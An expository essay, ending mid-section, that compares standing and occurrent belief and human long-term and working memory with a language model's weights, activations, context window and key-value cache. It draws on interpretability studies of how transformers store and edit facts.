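# Standing and occurrent belief as a model for weights and context in language models

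## Standing and occurrent belief, and the parts of a language model

In the philosophy of mind, a standing belief is one a person holds while not thinking about it, and an occurrent belief is one active in thought at a given moment. Psychologists draw a similar line between long-term memory, the large, lasting store of what a person has learned, and working memory, the small amount of information a person keeps ready for the current task. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have lasting and temporary parts. Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it processes any input, and these stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations, the numbers the model computes to produce the next word, are mostly gone a moment later. The model also uses the text in its context window, which is the limited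 amount it can take into account at once and includes its own earlier output.

The parallel is obvious, and people often use it when they talk about language models. They say a model "knows" a fact from its training, or "keeps in mind" what a user wrote ten messages ago. Whether these descriptions explain anything depends on what the words mean when applied to people and on how the model works.

### What philosophers mean by belief

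In everyday English, "I believe the shop is open" often signals doubt. Philosophers use "belief" more broadly, for the attitude of taking something to be true, however dull or certain it is. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk.

Belief is an attitude toward a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. A person can also hope or fear that a proposition is true, doubt it, or merely suppose it, so having a proposition in mind is not enough for believing it. A student who supposes for the sake of argument that Lyon is the capital of France represents that proposition without taking it to be true.

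In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) illustrates standing belief with his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he holds even when asleep. Suppose a child asks him at breakfast what the capital of France is, and "Paris" comes to mind. The belief is then occurrent. A minute later the conversation has moved on to football and the belief is no longer active, but we would still say he believes it. Chalmers suggests calling the active state "judgment", since "belief" suggests something that lasts. Many authors call standing belief "dispositional belief".

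This distinction rests on a more general difference between what something is prone to do and what it is doing. Salt in a dry jar is soluble, but only because it would dissolve under some conditions. Likewise, it would be strange to say someone has the standing belief about Paris if no question, map or travel plan could ever lead them to use it.

The usual account of how a standing belief becomes occurrent is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the warehouse model. A representation is an inner item that stands for something, as a word or a mark on a map does. On the warehouse model, a representation with the content "Paris is the capital of France" is stored in memory. When the person needs it for reasoning or planning, they recall it, and the belief is occurrent for as long as it is in use. The representation then returns to storage. Philosophers sometimes call this storage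 the "belief box", a metaphor for the role its contents play. The person treats them as true, as opposed to imagining them or wishing they were true.

However, most people who know that there are eight planets also seem to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, fewer than a thousand and so on, and they can hardly have stored a separate belief for each number. Philosophers therefore call a belief tacit if a person has never stored or considered it but it follows quickly from what they have stored. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the example that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States, which hardly anyone has had occasion to think. "Quickly" is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between tacit beliefs and things a person could work out but does not yet believe.

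Anyone who takes the warehouse picture of belief seriously is probably a representationalist. Representationalists hold that believing something requires an internal representation of it that plays the right role, such as being available for drawing inferences and choosing means to ends. By the encyclopedia's estimate, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view.

Dispositionalists hold that believing something is being disposed to act, think and react as if it were true, and that inner workings matter only because they produce that pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes an American tax lawyer and football fan. We have no idea what is inside Rudolfo's head, but it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points.

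Both camps can talk about standing beliefs, but occurrent belief is awkward for a strict dispositionalist. If a belief is a whole pattern of dispositions, then a passing thought about Paris is only a manifestation of that pattern and, strictly speaking, not a belief. This is another reason to call the thought a "judgment".

### Two models of memory

Experiments led psychologists to their own version of the warehouse. In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published what became the textbook account of human memory. Wixted (2023) introduced a reprint of it in *Atkinson and Shiffrin’s (1968) influential model overshadowed their contemporary theory*. Atkinson and Shiffrin divided memory into three stores. A sensory register holds a fresh impression very briefly, for several hundred milliseconds if it is a visual image. A short-term store, which they also called the person's "working memory",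 takes in selected material from the register and from long-term memory. Verbal material there fades in about 15 to 30 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it, as people do with a telephone number. The long-term store is relatively permanent, although new material can alter its contents or make them temporarily hard to retrieve.

Atkinson and Shiffrin used "transfer" between stores to mean copying, so the warehouse image is misleading here. When "Paris" comes to mind, the long-term store still holds everything it held before, and the working copy later fades without needing to be returned. On their account, information in the short-term store also leaves some trace in the long-term store for as long as it stays in the short-term store, and a stronger one if the person connects it with things already learned.

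Atkinson and Shiffrin thought the most convincing evidence for separate memory stores came from patients of the psychologist Brenda Milner who had damage to the hippocampal region on both sides of the brain. These patients could repeat a string of digits about as well as anyone, and by rehearsing could hold simple verbal material for minutes. They kept their old skills and most of their old memories but could add hardly anything new. Wixted points to a later and purer case, a patient known as EP, who repeated a list of four words without effort but had no memory of ever seeing a laboratory manager he had met about 200 times.

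The short-term store in this scheme was supposed to be a workspace as well as a holding area, but Baddeley and Hitch (1974), in *Working Memory*, noted that there was little evidence it was a workspace, and some evidence against it. Other researchers had described a patient who could hold only two digits at a time, yet had no general impairment in learning or in understanding language. If thinking took place in the short-term store, that patient should have had serious difficulty with both.

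So Baddeley and Hitch tried to produce a similar handicap in healthy people by filling their short-term memory while they did another task. In one experiment, 12 undergraduates read sentences such as "A is not preceded by B", each followed by a pair of letters, and judged as fast as they could whether the sentence described the pair correctly. They took 2.79 seconds on average without an extra task, 3.13 seconds while repeating "the", and 4.27 seconds while repeating a random six-digit number. The extra load slowed the harder sentences most. Errors rose only slightly, from 8.1% to 10.3%, under the six-digit load, and in a separate experiment a load of one or two letters did not affect speed.

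The students could still reason while holding six digits in their heads, but more slowly. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that working memory has at its core a limited "work space" that people divide between storing and processing information, and a speech-based buffer that can hold a few items with little effect on the rest. They called the controlling part the central executive and suspected a separate store for visual material. Their account also made sense of the troublesome patient, who they thought had lost the buffer but kept the executive.

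The model has changed since. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, report that early studies gave little support to the idea of a trade-off between storage and processing inside the executive. The three later came to treat the executive purely as a means of directing attention. They have also added other buffers, and rival theories divide the system differently. But the basic idea that working memory is a small amount of information a person keeps available to do something with has held up well.

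If beliefs are representations, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini put it, a belief is occurrent when its content becomes active, for example by entering working memory, and standing while its content is only in storage. When the child asks the question, a copy of "Paris is the capital of France" passes from the parent's long-term memory into working memory, and the parent judges that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers disagree about whether entering working memory makes a belief occurrent, but as a first approximation, this is the standard way to connect their distinction with the psychologists'.

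Occurrent and standing belief correspond only loosely to working and long-term memory, because both kinds of memory hold things that are not beliefs. The undergraduates in the 1974 experiment held random digits in working memory, and digits are not something a person believes. Half of the sentences they read were false, so they had to hold a false sentence in mind to reject it. Something held in working memory is a judgment only if the person takes it to be true. Long-term memory also holds skills that are not beliefs, such as how to ride a bicycle.

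### One prompt, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. When someone gives one the words "The capital of France is", the network runs once to predict the next piece of text. This run is called a forward pass.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The five common words here would typically make five tokens. Rarer words take more, and the number varies between models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of Meta's Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The software then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in a table that is part of the weights. At this point the vector for "France" reflects nothing about its sentence except, in some designs, the word's position.

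The five vectors now go through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which works through this same prompt, describes a layer's output as the sum of its input, the attention output and the feed-forward output. The running total at each token's position is the residual stream, which is the closest thing a transformer has to a record of work in progress on that token.

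Attention layers are the only place where information passes from one position to another. At each position, the layer computes three more vectors from the running total: a query, a key and a value. At "is", for example, it compares the query with the keys at "is" and all earlier positions. It then mixes the values from those positions into the running total at "is", with larger shares from positions whose keys match the query better. Each layer does this many times in parallel, with different weights each time.

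A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The position of "capital" therefore has no access to "France", and the model can process the two words together only at "France" or at "is".

The feed-forward part works on each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate numbers, reduces some of these and lets others through, and then converts the result back to the original length. At the position of "is", it can therefore use information about "capital" only if attention has already brought that information there.

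After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. As Lincroft and colleagues explain, it does this at every position, so it also predicts what follows "The capital of", even though the prompt already contains the next word. To continue the text, the software uses only the probabilities at the last position, where any competent model gives "Paris" a high probability. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

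The word "Paris" was not in the prompt. A forward pass uses only the weights and the input text, so the connection between France and Paris must have come from the weights.

Adding "Paris" to the end of the prompt doesn't change the numbers at the five earlier positions, because no position draws on a later one. In practice, the software therefore saves the keys and values from each layer in a key-value cache and reuses them, instead of running the entire text through all the layers again for every new token. In a model with 96 layers, the five-token prompt produces 480 pairs of keys and values, if we count each layer's parallel comparisons together, and every further token adds 96 more. On the next pass, the model computes only the new token's vectors and compares its queries with the saved keys.

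The cache is more than a transcript, because the saved numbers for "France" at layer 40 carry the results of processing "The capital of France" through 39 layers. But the model can recompute the whole cache from its weights and the text, so deleting it adds computing time but loses no information.

### What lasts, and for how long

| Part | Once the next token is out | After the conversation | With the machine off |
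|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Remain on disk |
| Residual stream and other activations | Gone, except for the keys and values in the cache | Gone | Gone |
| Key-value cache | Still there, and growing | Usually gone; some operators keep it for a while for reuse | Gone, unless the operator saved it to disk |
| Output probabilities | Gone; only the chosen token remains | Gone | Gone |
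| Text of the conversation | Still there, one token longer | Remains if someone saves it | Remains if someone saved it |

The bottom row needs a qualification, because a saved transcript has no effect on the model until somebody puts it back into a context window. A user who opens a new conversation gets the same weights and an empty context window. Chat products that appear to remember their users generally save notes and insert them into later prompts, where the model processes them like any other text.

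Ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights, whatever the user says. To change them, a developer has to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, someone could load the same weights a year later, enter "The capital of France is", and get the same probabilities for the next word, apart from tiny rounding differences.

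## The proposal that weights hold standing beliefs and activations hold occurrent ones

A language model's weights hold the connection between France and Paris whether or not anyone asks about it. When someone asks, the activations briefly reflect it. This looks a lot like a standing belief becoming occurrent, and some philosophers have proposed that it is that or something close to it.

Chalmers proposes, in two short parenthetical remarks, that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. He does not argue separately for either remark, presumably because the match seemed obvious to him.

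Chalmers draws the same distinction for desires and other attitudes, so activations could encode a goal or a supposition as well as a judgment. He points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A system can also represent a whole proposition without believing it, so at most some patterns of activation are occurrent beliefs.

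Chalmers wants the distinction for a project he calls thought logging, in which a second system would take a full computational description of an AI system and list the AI system's attitudes over time. In his toy example, the log of a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Since a complete list of standing beliefs might be infinite, he suggests that the log could cover only active attitudes. Under the proposed mapping, the builder of such a log would look in the activations for what the system is judging now, and in the weights for what it would judge if the subject came up.

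Chalmers also deliberately sets a low standard for what counts as an attitude. He is willing to speak of "generalized" attitudes even for a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. His mapping could therefore be right even if no language model has a mind.

In a footnote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use the same mapping to answer an argument they draw from the philosopher Grace Helton, that a system has beliefs only if it can change them in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but its activations change with what the user writes. They reply that a model could therefore have occurrent beliefs even if it has no standing ones. Its weights would then contain unchanging representations that fall short of belief but could still guide action and inference.

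Chalmers therefore agrees with Goldstein and Levinstein about where these states are located, but may disagree with them about what the states are. The fallback position in the footnote is strange in the Paris case, because a language model would judge that Paris is the capital of France every time someone asked but never believe it in between. On the warehouse model, such a judgment is just a standing belief in use.

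Some judgments, though, have no standing belief behind them, including Goldstein and Levinstein's main example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square's color, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

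The Othello result is good evidence that the activations represent the board and that the model uses this representation. But the weights cannot already contain the fact that a certain square is black in this game, because the board is new each time. They contain whatever the model needs to work that out from the moves. Similarly, a person who looks out of the window and judges that it is raining is forming a new belief, not recalling one they already held. The result therefore supports the claim that activations hold occurrent beliefs, but it is little evidence about whether weights hold standing ones.

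### The idea in the 1980s

The mapping is about forty years old. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the best-known work of connectionism, which modeled the mind with artificial neural networks. A connectionist network consists of many simple units and the connections between them. Each unit has a level of activation, which changes from moment to moment as signals arrive. Each connection has a strength, now called a weight, which changes much more slowly, through learning. *Parallel Distributed Processing* located the network's knowledge in the weights and treated a pattern of activation across the units as the active representation of whatever the network was processing.

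They also saw that this differed from the warehouse picture, in which the stored item and the active item are the same sort of thing. Their networks store nothing resembling the active pattern, only connection strengths that allow the network to re-create the pattern when a suitable cue arrives.

Whether that counts as *holding* a belief depends on the theory of belief. A dispositionalist should accept that it does, since weights that reliably produce the right behavior when the occasion arises provide the basis for a disposition. A representationalist will want to know whether anything in the idle weights stands for the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. Representationalists can more easily accept the claim about activations, because an active pattern that stands for something is a natural candidate for an occurrent belief, but a strict dispositionalist doesn't think a passing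 state is a belief at all. So each half of the mapping suits a different theory of belief, and anyone who accepts both halves needs to explain how the two are compatible.

The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie took up the connectionist distinction in *A Connectionist Theory of Phenomenal Experience* (1999). They called a stable pattern of activation an explicit representation, and called information potentially explicit if a network could turn it into such a pattern but had not yet done so. They proposed that conscious experience is identical to the brain's explicit representation of information.

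The mapping for language models does not depend on that last step, which would be hard to apply to a transformer. O'Brien and Opie meant patterns that a network settles into and maintains for a while, but a transformer computes each layer's activations once and moves on to the next layer.

### Long-term memory, working memory and RAM

Engineers tend to prefer the psychologists' terms. In *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of human and machine memory, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) match the weights to long-term memory and the context window to working memory, which they say is mainly a key-value cache. *ForgetBench* (2026), a test of how well models retain new facts in their weights, takes the split directly from Atkinson and Shiffrin. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention as a "content-addressable working memory", meaning that the model finds earlier material by its content,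 as when a query matches a key. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the text and cache do not automatically become long-term memory, however long they last.

But the labels vary a good deal. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) includes a scheme with all three of Atkinson and Shiffrin's stores, in which the prompt is sensory memory, the processing of the immediate context is short-term memory, and an external database or other dedicated structure is long-term memory. Ordinary weights aren't part of that scheme. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026), "parametric memory" means knowledge in the weights, and "activation memory" means saved keys and values. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) use "parametric memory" for weights, activations and the cache, because all three are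 inside the model.

This matters less to engineers than it would to philosophers. An engineer deciding where a chatbot should store a customer's address needs to know how long the information will last and how easily someone can correct or delete it. Han and colleagues rate external stores best for deleting information and tracking its source, and memory inside the model worst. They use terms from human memory to suggest questions for designers, and warn against treating those terms as evidence that human and machine memory are cognitively equivalent.

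Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and director of AI at Tesla, has done much to popularize the comparison. In *Intro to Large Language Models*, a talk for a general audience, Karpathy (2023) compared the context window to RAM, the fast temporary memory that holds whatever a computer is working on. This was part of a larger analogy in which the language model is the core of an operating system and the disk and the internet are its storage. Two years later, in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he likened the model to a computer's processor and the context window to its memory.

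In this picture, the weights are part of the processor, and long-term storage is somewhere else. Karpathy gave the weights a different role in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called a model's knowledge from training a "hazy recollection", like a person's memory of something read a year ago, and compared the key-value cache to working memory. He said that a model asked about a book will often be roughly right, but that its answers get much better when it is given the full chapter.

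The weights can play both roles because they contain facts and also determine how the model processes every input, including text it has never seen before. In the same interview, Karpathy said that training gives a model both knowledge and the methods it uses to solve problems, and that he would like to remove some of the knowledge and keep the methods. In a post included in Wang (2025), *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, he adds habits, which he thinks come from fine-tuning. Human long-term memory also holds more than beliefs, so this is no objection to comparing it with weights. But it means that a model's weights as a whole can't be its standing beliefs. Those beliefs, if there are any, are something in the weights or something the weights make possible.

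Patel compared storage per token to explain why the context seems much more vivid than the weights. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, the model has about 0.07 bits of weights for each training token. The key-value cache grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context, which is about 35 million times as much.

These are amounts of storage space, not information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the identity of one token can carry at most 17 bits. The model computes everything else in those 320 kilobytes from its weights and the earlier text. The cache keeps the text in a form that the model can use immediately, which is all that Karpathy's example of the book chapter requires.

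### Two different pairings

Chalmers pairs the weights with activations, while the memory surveys pair them with the context. The two pairings classify ordinary cases differently, but they are easy to confuse because the keys and values saved in the cache were originally activations.

Suppose a user mentions in her first message that her brother is allergic to peanuts, discusses her tax return for the next 30,000 tokens, and then asks for a recipe for a family dinner. If the context window is working memory, the allergy was in working memory throughout the tax discussion. If occurrent states are in the current activations, the allergy was probably not occurrent for most of that discussion and became occurrent when she asked for the recipe.

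In a model with 96 layers, those 30,000 tokens leave about 2.9 million pairs of keys and values in the cache. With standard attention, the model checks every pair for each new token, so none of the cache is idle in the sense of being skipped. But in each comparison the positions' shares of attention add up to 100%, so the average share across 30,000 positions is about 0.003%. Most saved states contribute very little to any particular token. The human case is different here too, because a person doing a tax return does not check every earlier remark for relevance at each word.

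*United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) raises a similar objection from psychology. It describes working memory as a limited capacity to actively hold and manipulate information, and argues that equating this capacity with the number of tokens that fit in the context window is a mistake. On that view, a model could struggle with a short but complicated problem while its context window is nearly empty.

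The peanut example is also a problem for the philosophers' version. Chalmers defines a standing attitude as one that is typically inactive but can become active. Information about the allergy fits that definition during the tax return, and it isn't in the weights. Either a model can have standing states in its context, or "activation" has to include saved numbers that are doing almost nothing. The first option seems better, since such numbers are poor candidates for active thought. If so, weights are only one of the places where standing states could be.

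An operator can also run thousands of conversations on the same weights at once, each with its own text, cache and activations. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the possibility that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, which would help explain why a model's behavior changes so much with the prompt. On that view, if the weights hold standing beliefs, thousands of agents would share the same store of them, whereas people who share an opinion each store it in their own memory.

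| Item | How long it lasts | What changes it | Human state that people match it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Training, fine-tuning or direct editing | Standing belief (Chalmers); long-term memory (Liang and colleagues) |
| Context text | For the conversation, or longer if someone saves it | New messages, the model's own output, and software that adds or removes text | Working memory (Liang and colleagues) |
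| Cached states | Usually for the conversation; the model can recompute them from the text | Each new token adds to them; software can drop or compress old ones | Working memory (Karpathy, speaking to Patel) |
| Current activations | One forward pass, apart from the keys and values that go into the cache | Every new token | Occurrent belief (Chalmers; Goldstein and Levinstein) |

### Six predictions

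Calling something in the weights a standing belief explains something only if what we know about standing beliefs in people is also true of models. If the comparison is good, we should expect the following.

1. **Stored content persists when idle.** A person's beliefs survive sleep, and a model's weights obviously survive a shutdown, but so does any file on a disk. The interesting claim is that this particular content persists in them, so that researchers could find what distinguishes a model that has learned the fact from one that hasn't, even while neither is running.

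2. **Recall makes that same content active.** When a prompt calls for the capital of France, the activations should represent that Paris is the capital, and they should do so because of what the weights contain. If someone alters the stored fact, the active one should change with it. Merely raising the probability of the word "Paris" would not be enough.

3. **One stored content serves many uses.** A person uses the same belief to answer a quiz question, to reject the claim that Lyon is the capital, and to work out where to find the French parliament. If a model needs a separate association for each of these, its weights contain a collection of habits that happen to agree with one another.

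4. **Few contents are active at once.** Someone thinking about France is not also judging that copper conducts electricity. Counting busy weights won't settle whether models are similar. In many transformers every weight in the layers takes part in every pass, although *Memory for Large Language Models* also describes designs that select only some of them for each input. The test has to be how many facts are affecting the output.

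5. **Evidence revises it.** A person who gets convincing evidence that France has moved its capital to Lyon will stop believing that it is Paris, and will still have changed her mind tomorrow. The same evidence in a context window leaves the weights exactly as they were. If the model revises anything, it must be something else, or something that lasts only as long as the context does.

6. **Active thought can leave lasting traces.** In Atkinson and Shiffrin's model of human memory, merely holding something in mind is enough for this. A forward pass leaves no trace in the weights. If a model's conclusions are to last, they have to get there by a longer route, such as later training on text that the model itself has written.

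## How facts are stored in weights, and whether each is a separate belief

If a model's weights hold the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France, they must differ from the weights of a model that never learned it. Researchers have looked for that difference mainly in the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. A single fact usually depends on many parts of the network, and each part is involved in storing many facts, although researchers can now change single facts in the feed-forward layers, which suggests that each fact has its own place. Three philosophers argued in 1990 that a network that stores facts in this overlapping way would contain no beliefs.

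### A feed-forward layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a long list of entries, each with a key and a value. The layer compares the key with the vector it receives, and the value is what the entry adds to the output if the two match. Attention has keys and values too, but it computes them afresh for each token, whereas these are fixed weights. If x is the incoming vector, then

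output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + f(x · k₃) v₃ + …

To get x · k₁, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, so the total tends to be large when x points in the same direction as the key. The function f is usually simple, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Researchers call each entry a neuron, and f(x · k₁) is the first neuron's activation. Many recent models use a slightly more complicated formula, but the output is still a sum of values, each multiplied by an activation.

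Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and a layer with three entries receives "France" as (0.9, 0.1). We can read the two numbers in each entry's value as scores for "Paris" and "Madrid", respectively.

| Entry | Key | Match with France | Value (Paris, Madrid) | Contribution (Paris, Madrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) |
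| Total | | | | (2.5, 0.9) |

"Paris" has the higher total, but all three entries contributed. If the input for Spain is (0.1, 0.9), the totals are reversed, and the third entry contributes exactly as much as it did for France. Deleting the third entry would leave both answers right. Deleting the first would make "Madrid" the answer for France, by 0.9 to 0.7. The first entry raises the score for "Paris" whenever something like France comes up. Nothing in it is about capitals, which is a reason not to call it the belief that Paris is the capital of France, even though the right answer for France depends on it.

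Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 entries in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 text fragments that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the fragments. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows.

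These are topics a text can have or ways it can end, not facts. The entries also work in large groups. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the entries in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry. The memory in this account is therefore not much like a store of separate facts.

### Finding a fact by damaging the input

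*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which uses three kinds of model run to find which of these layers matter for a particular fact.

1. The model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right answer is "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.
2. They run the same prompt again, but add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
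3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one position and one layer they put back the saved vector from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the model needed.

They repeated the third step for 1,000 facts at every position and layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject and about a third of the way up the network, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

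Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes processing the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. But tracing manipulates activations, not weights, so it gives stronger evidence about where information is present during a run than about where it is stored between runs.

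### Rewriting one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes an attempt to change a fact by changing a model's weights. The method treats the second half of a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values, where a key is the whole pattern of activations across the neurons. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method first runs the model on 50 short random texts ending in "The Space Needle" and averages the resulting patterns to get the key. It then searches for a new value, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it alters the weights of one layer so that the key produces the new value.

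The formula for the last step is W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. W is the table of old values, k is the key, Λ is proportional to the difference between the desired output and the original output, and C summarizes which activation patterns are common in ordinary text. The change is "rank-one" because it adds different multiples of the same vector to all the values.

The toy layer helps show what C is for. Suppose we want it to answer "Lyon" for France, so we give each value a third score, for "Lyon", which starts at zero. France's pattern of activations is (0.9, 0.1, 0.7). The simplest way to raise France's "Lyon" score to 2.5 is to increase each value's "Lyon" score in proportion to its activation, by 1.72, 0.19 and 1.34. But this also raises Spain's "Lyon" score to about 1.3, mainly through the third entry, which the two countries share. If we take Spain's pattern into account, we can instead change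 the three scores by +2.19, −0.93 and +0.88, which still gives France 2.5 but gives Spain almost exactly zero.

The careful edit changes every entry but affects only one answer. Two facts can therefore share all their parts and still be changed separately.

The editing method also worked well on real models. Meng and colleagues tested it with thousands of false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the true one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when they rephrased the prompt. They also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was correct. The model preferred that answer 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% after. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement reduced this to 40.4%.

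One edit to a model's weights changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine and had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. The edit included neither vaccines nor Lister, so the result looks more like a change of belief than a change in which word follows "Pierre Curie's area of work is".

### What the edits leave unchanged

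Meng and colleagues also noted that their edits work in one direction. Editing the model's stored location for the Space Needle does not change its answer about which landmark Seattle is famous for. Changing that answer takes a second edit. Unedited models have a related weakness, known as the reversal curse.

Facts that follow from the edited one are a harder test. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) gave the example of editing a model to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son. A person who learned this would also conclude that Jack is the brother of Johnny's daughter Lily-Rose. The editing methods they tested often failed to make such related changes.

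An edit can therefore change answers about similar subjects that should have stayed the same, while failing to change answers that follow logically from the new fact. If someone's answers about a monument's location changed but her travel plans didn't, we would doubt that her belief had changed. These failures may be partly due to the editing method, however. An edit changes one layer in one step, whereas the model originally learned the fact from many different texts, each of which could change any of its weights.

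In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a deeper problem with using edits to infer where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues had shown that, on average, edits generalize best in the middle layers that tracing identifies. Hase and colleagues compared edit success with tracing results for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing finds that fact.

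Tracing where a fact is stored did not help predict which layer to edit. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that editors normally change, yet edits to the usual layers still worked. Further experiments tested erasing and strengthening facts, in case those tasks depended more on location, but the tracing results were still almost useless for choosing a layer.

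Their explanation is that a large enough addition to the residual stream in one layer can override whatever the other layers contribute. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit therefore shows that a layer *can* determine the answer, but not that the original answer came from there.

These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, but the method is still in use. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies it to moral judgments, also in GPT-2 XL, but uses the editing software's default layer instead of causal tracing to choose a layer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that a rank-one edit leaves a pattern in the weights that researchers can use to identify the edited layer and the kind of relation changed. Inserted facts are thus easier to find than facts the model learned in training, which is another reason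 not to draw conclusions about learned facts from inserted ones.

### How much a weight can hold

One could still hope that with better tools we would find one neuron, or a few, for each fact. Simple arithmetic makes this unlikely.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies containing a known amount of information. Models that saw each fact about a thousand times stored about two bits per weight, although a weight usually takes up 16 bits on disk. Those that saw each fact a hundred times stored about half as much. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which a model can reproduce only by memorizing them, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight.

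Facts in a language model almost certainly have to share neurons. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, each with roughly 12,000 weights. At two bits per weight, one neuron could hold about 25,000 bits, while picking a capital from a thousand candidate cities takes only about ten bits. If each fact took up a whole neuron, the model would leave nearly all of its capacity unused and could learn fewer than half a million facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model of about this size can store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

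### The argument that networks contain no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) uses this kind of sharing to argue that eliminativism is true if certain connectionist networks are the right model of human memory. Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs and that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, is a false theory.

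They began with what ordinary talk assumes about beliefs. In their definition, which Frances Egan quotes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, beliefs have to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other states and behavior. Each belief has a content, and a person can gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest. For example, someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else.

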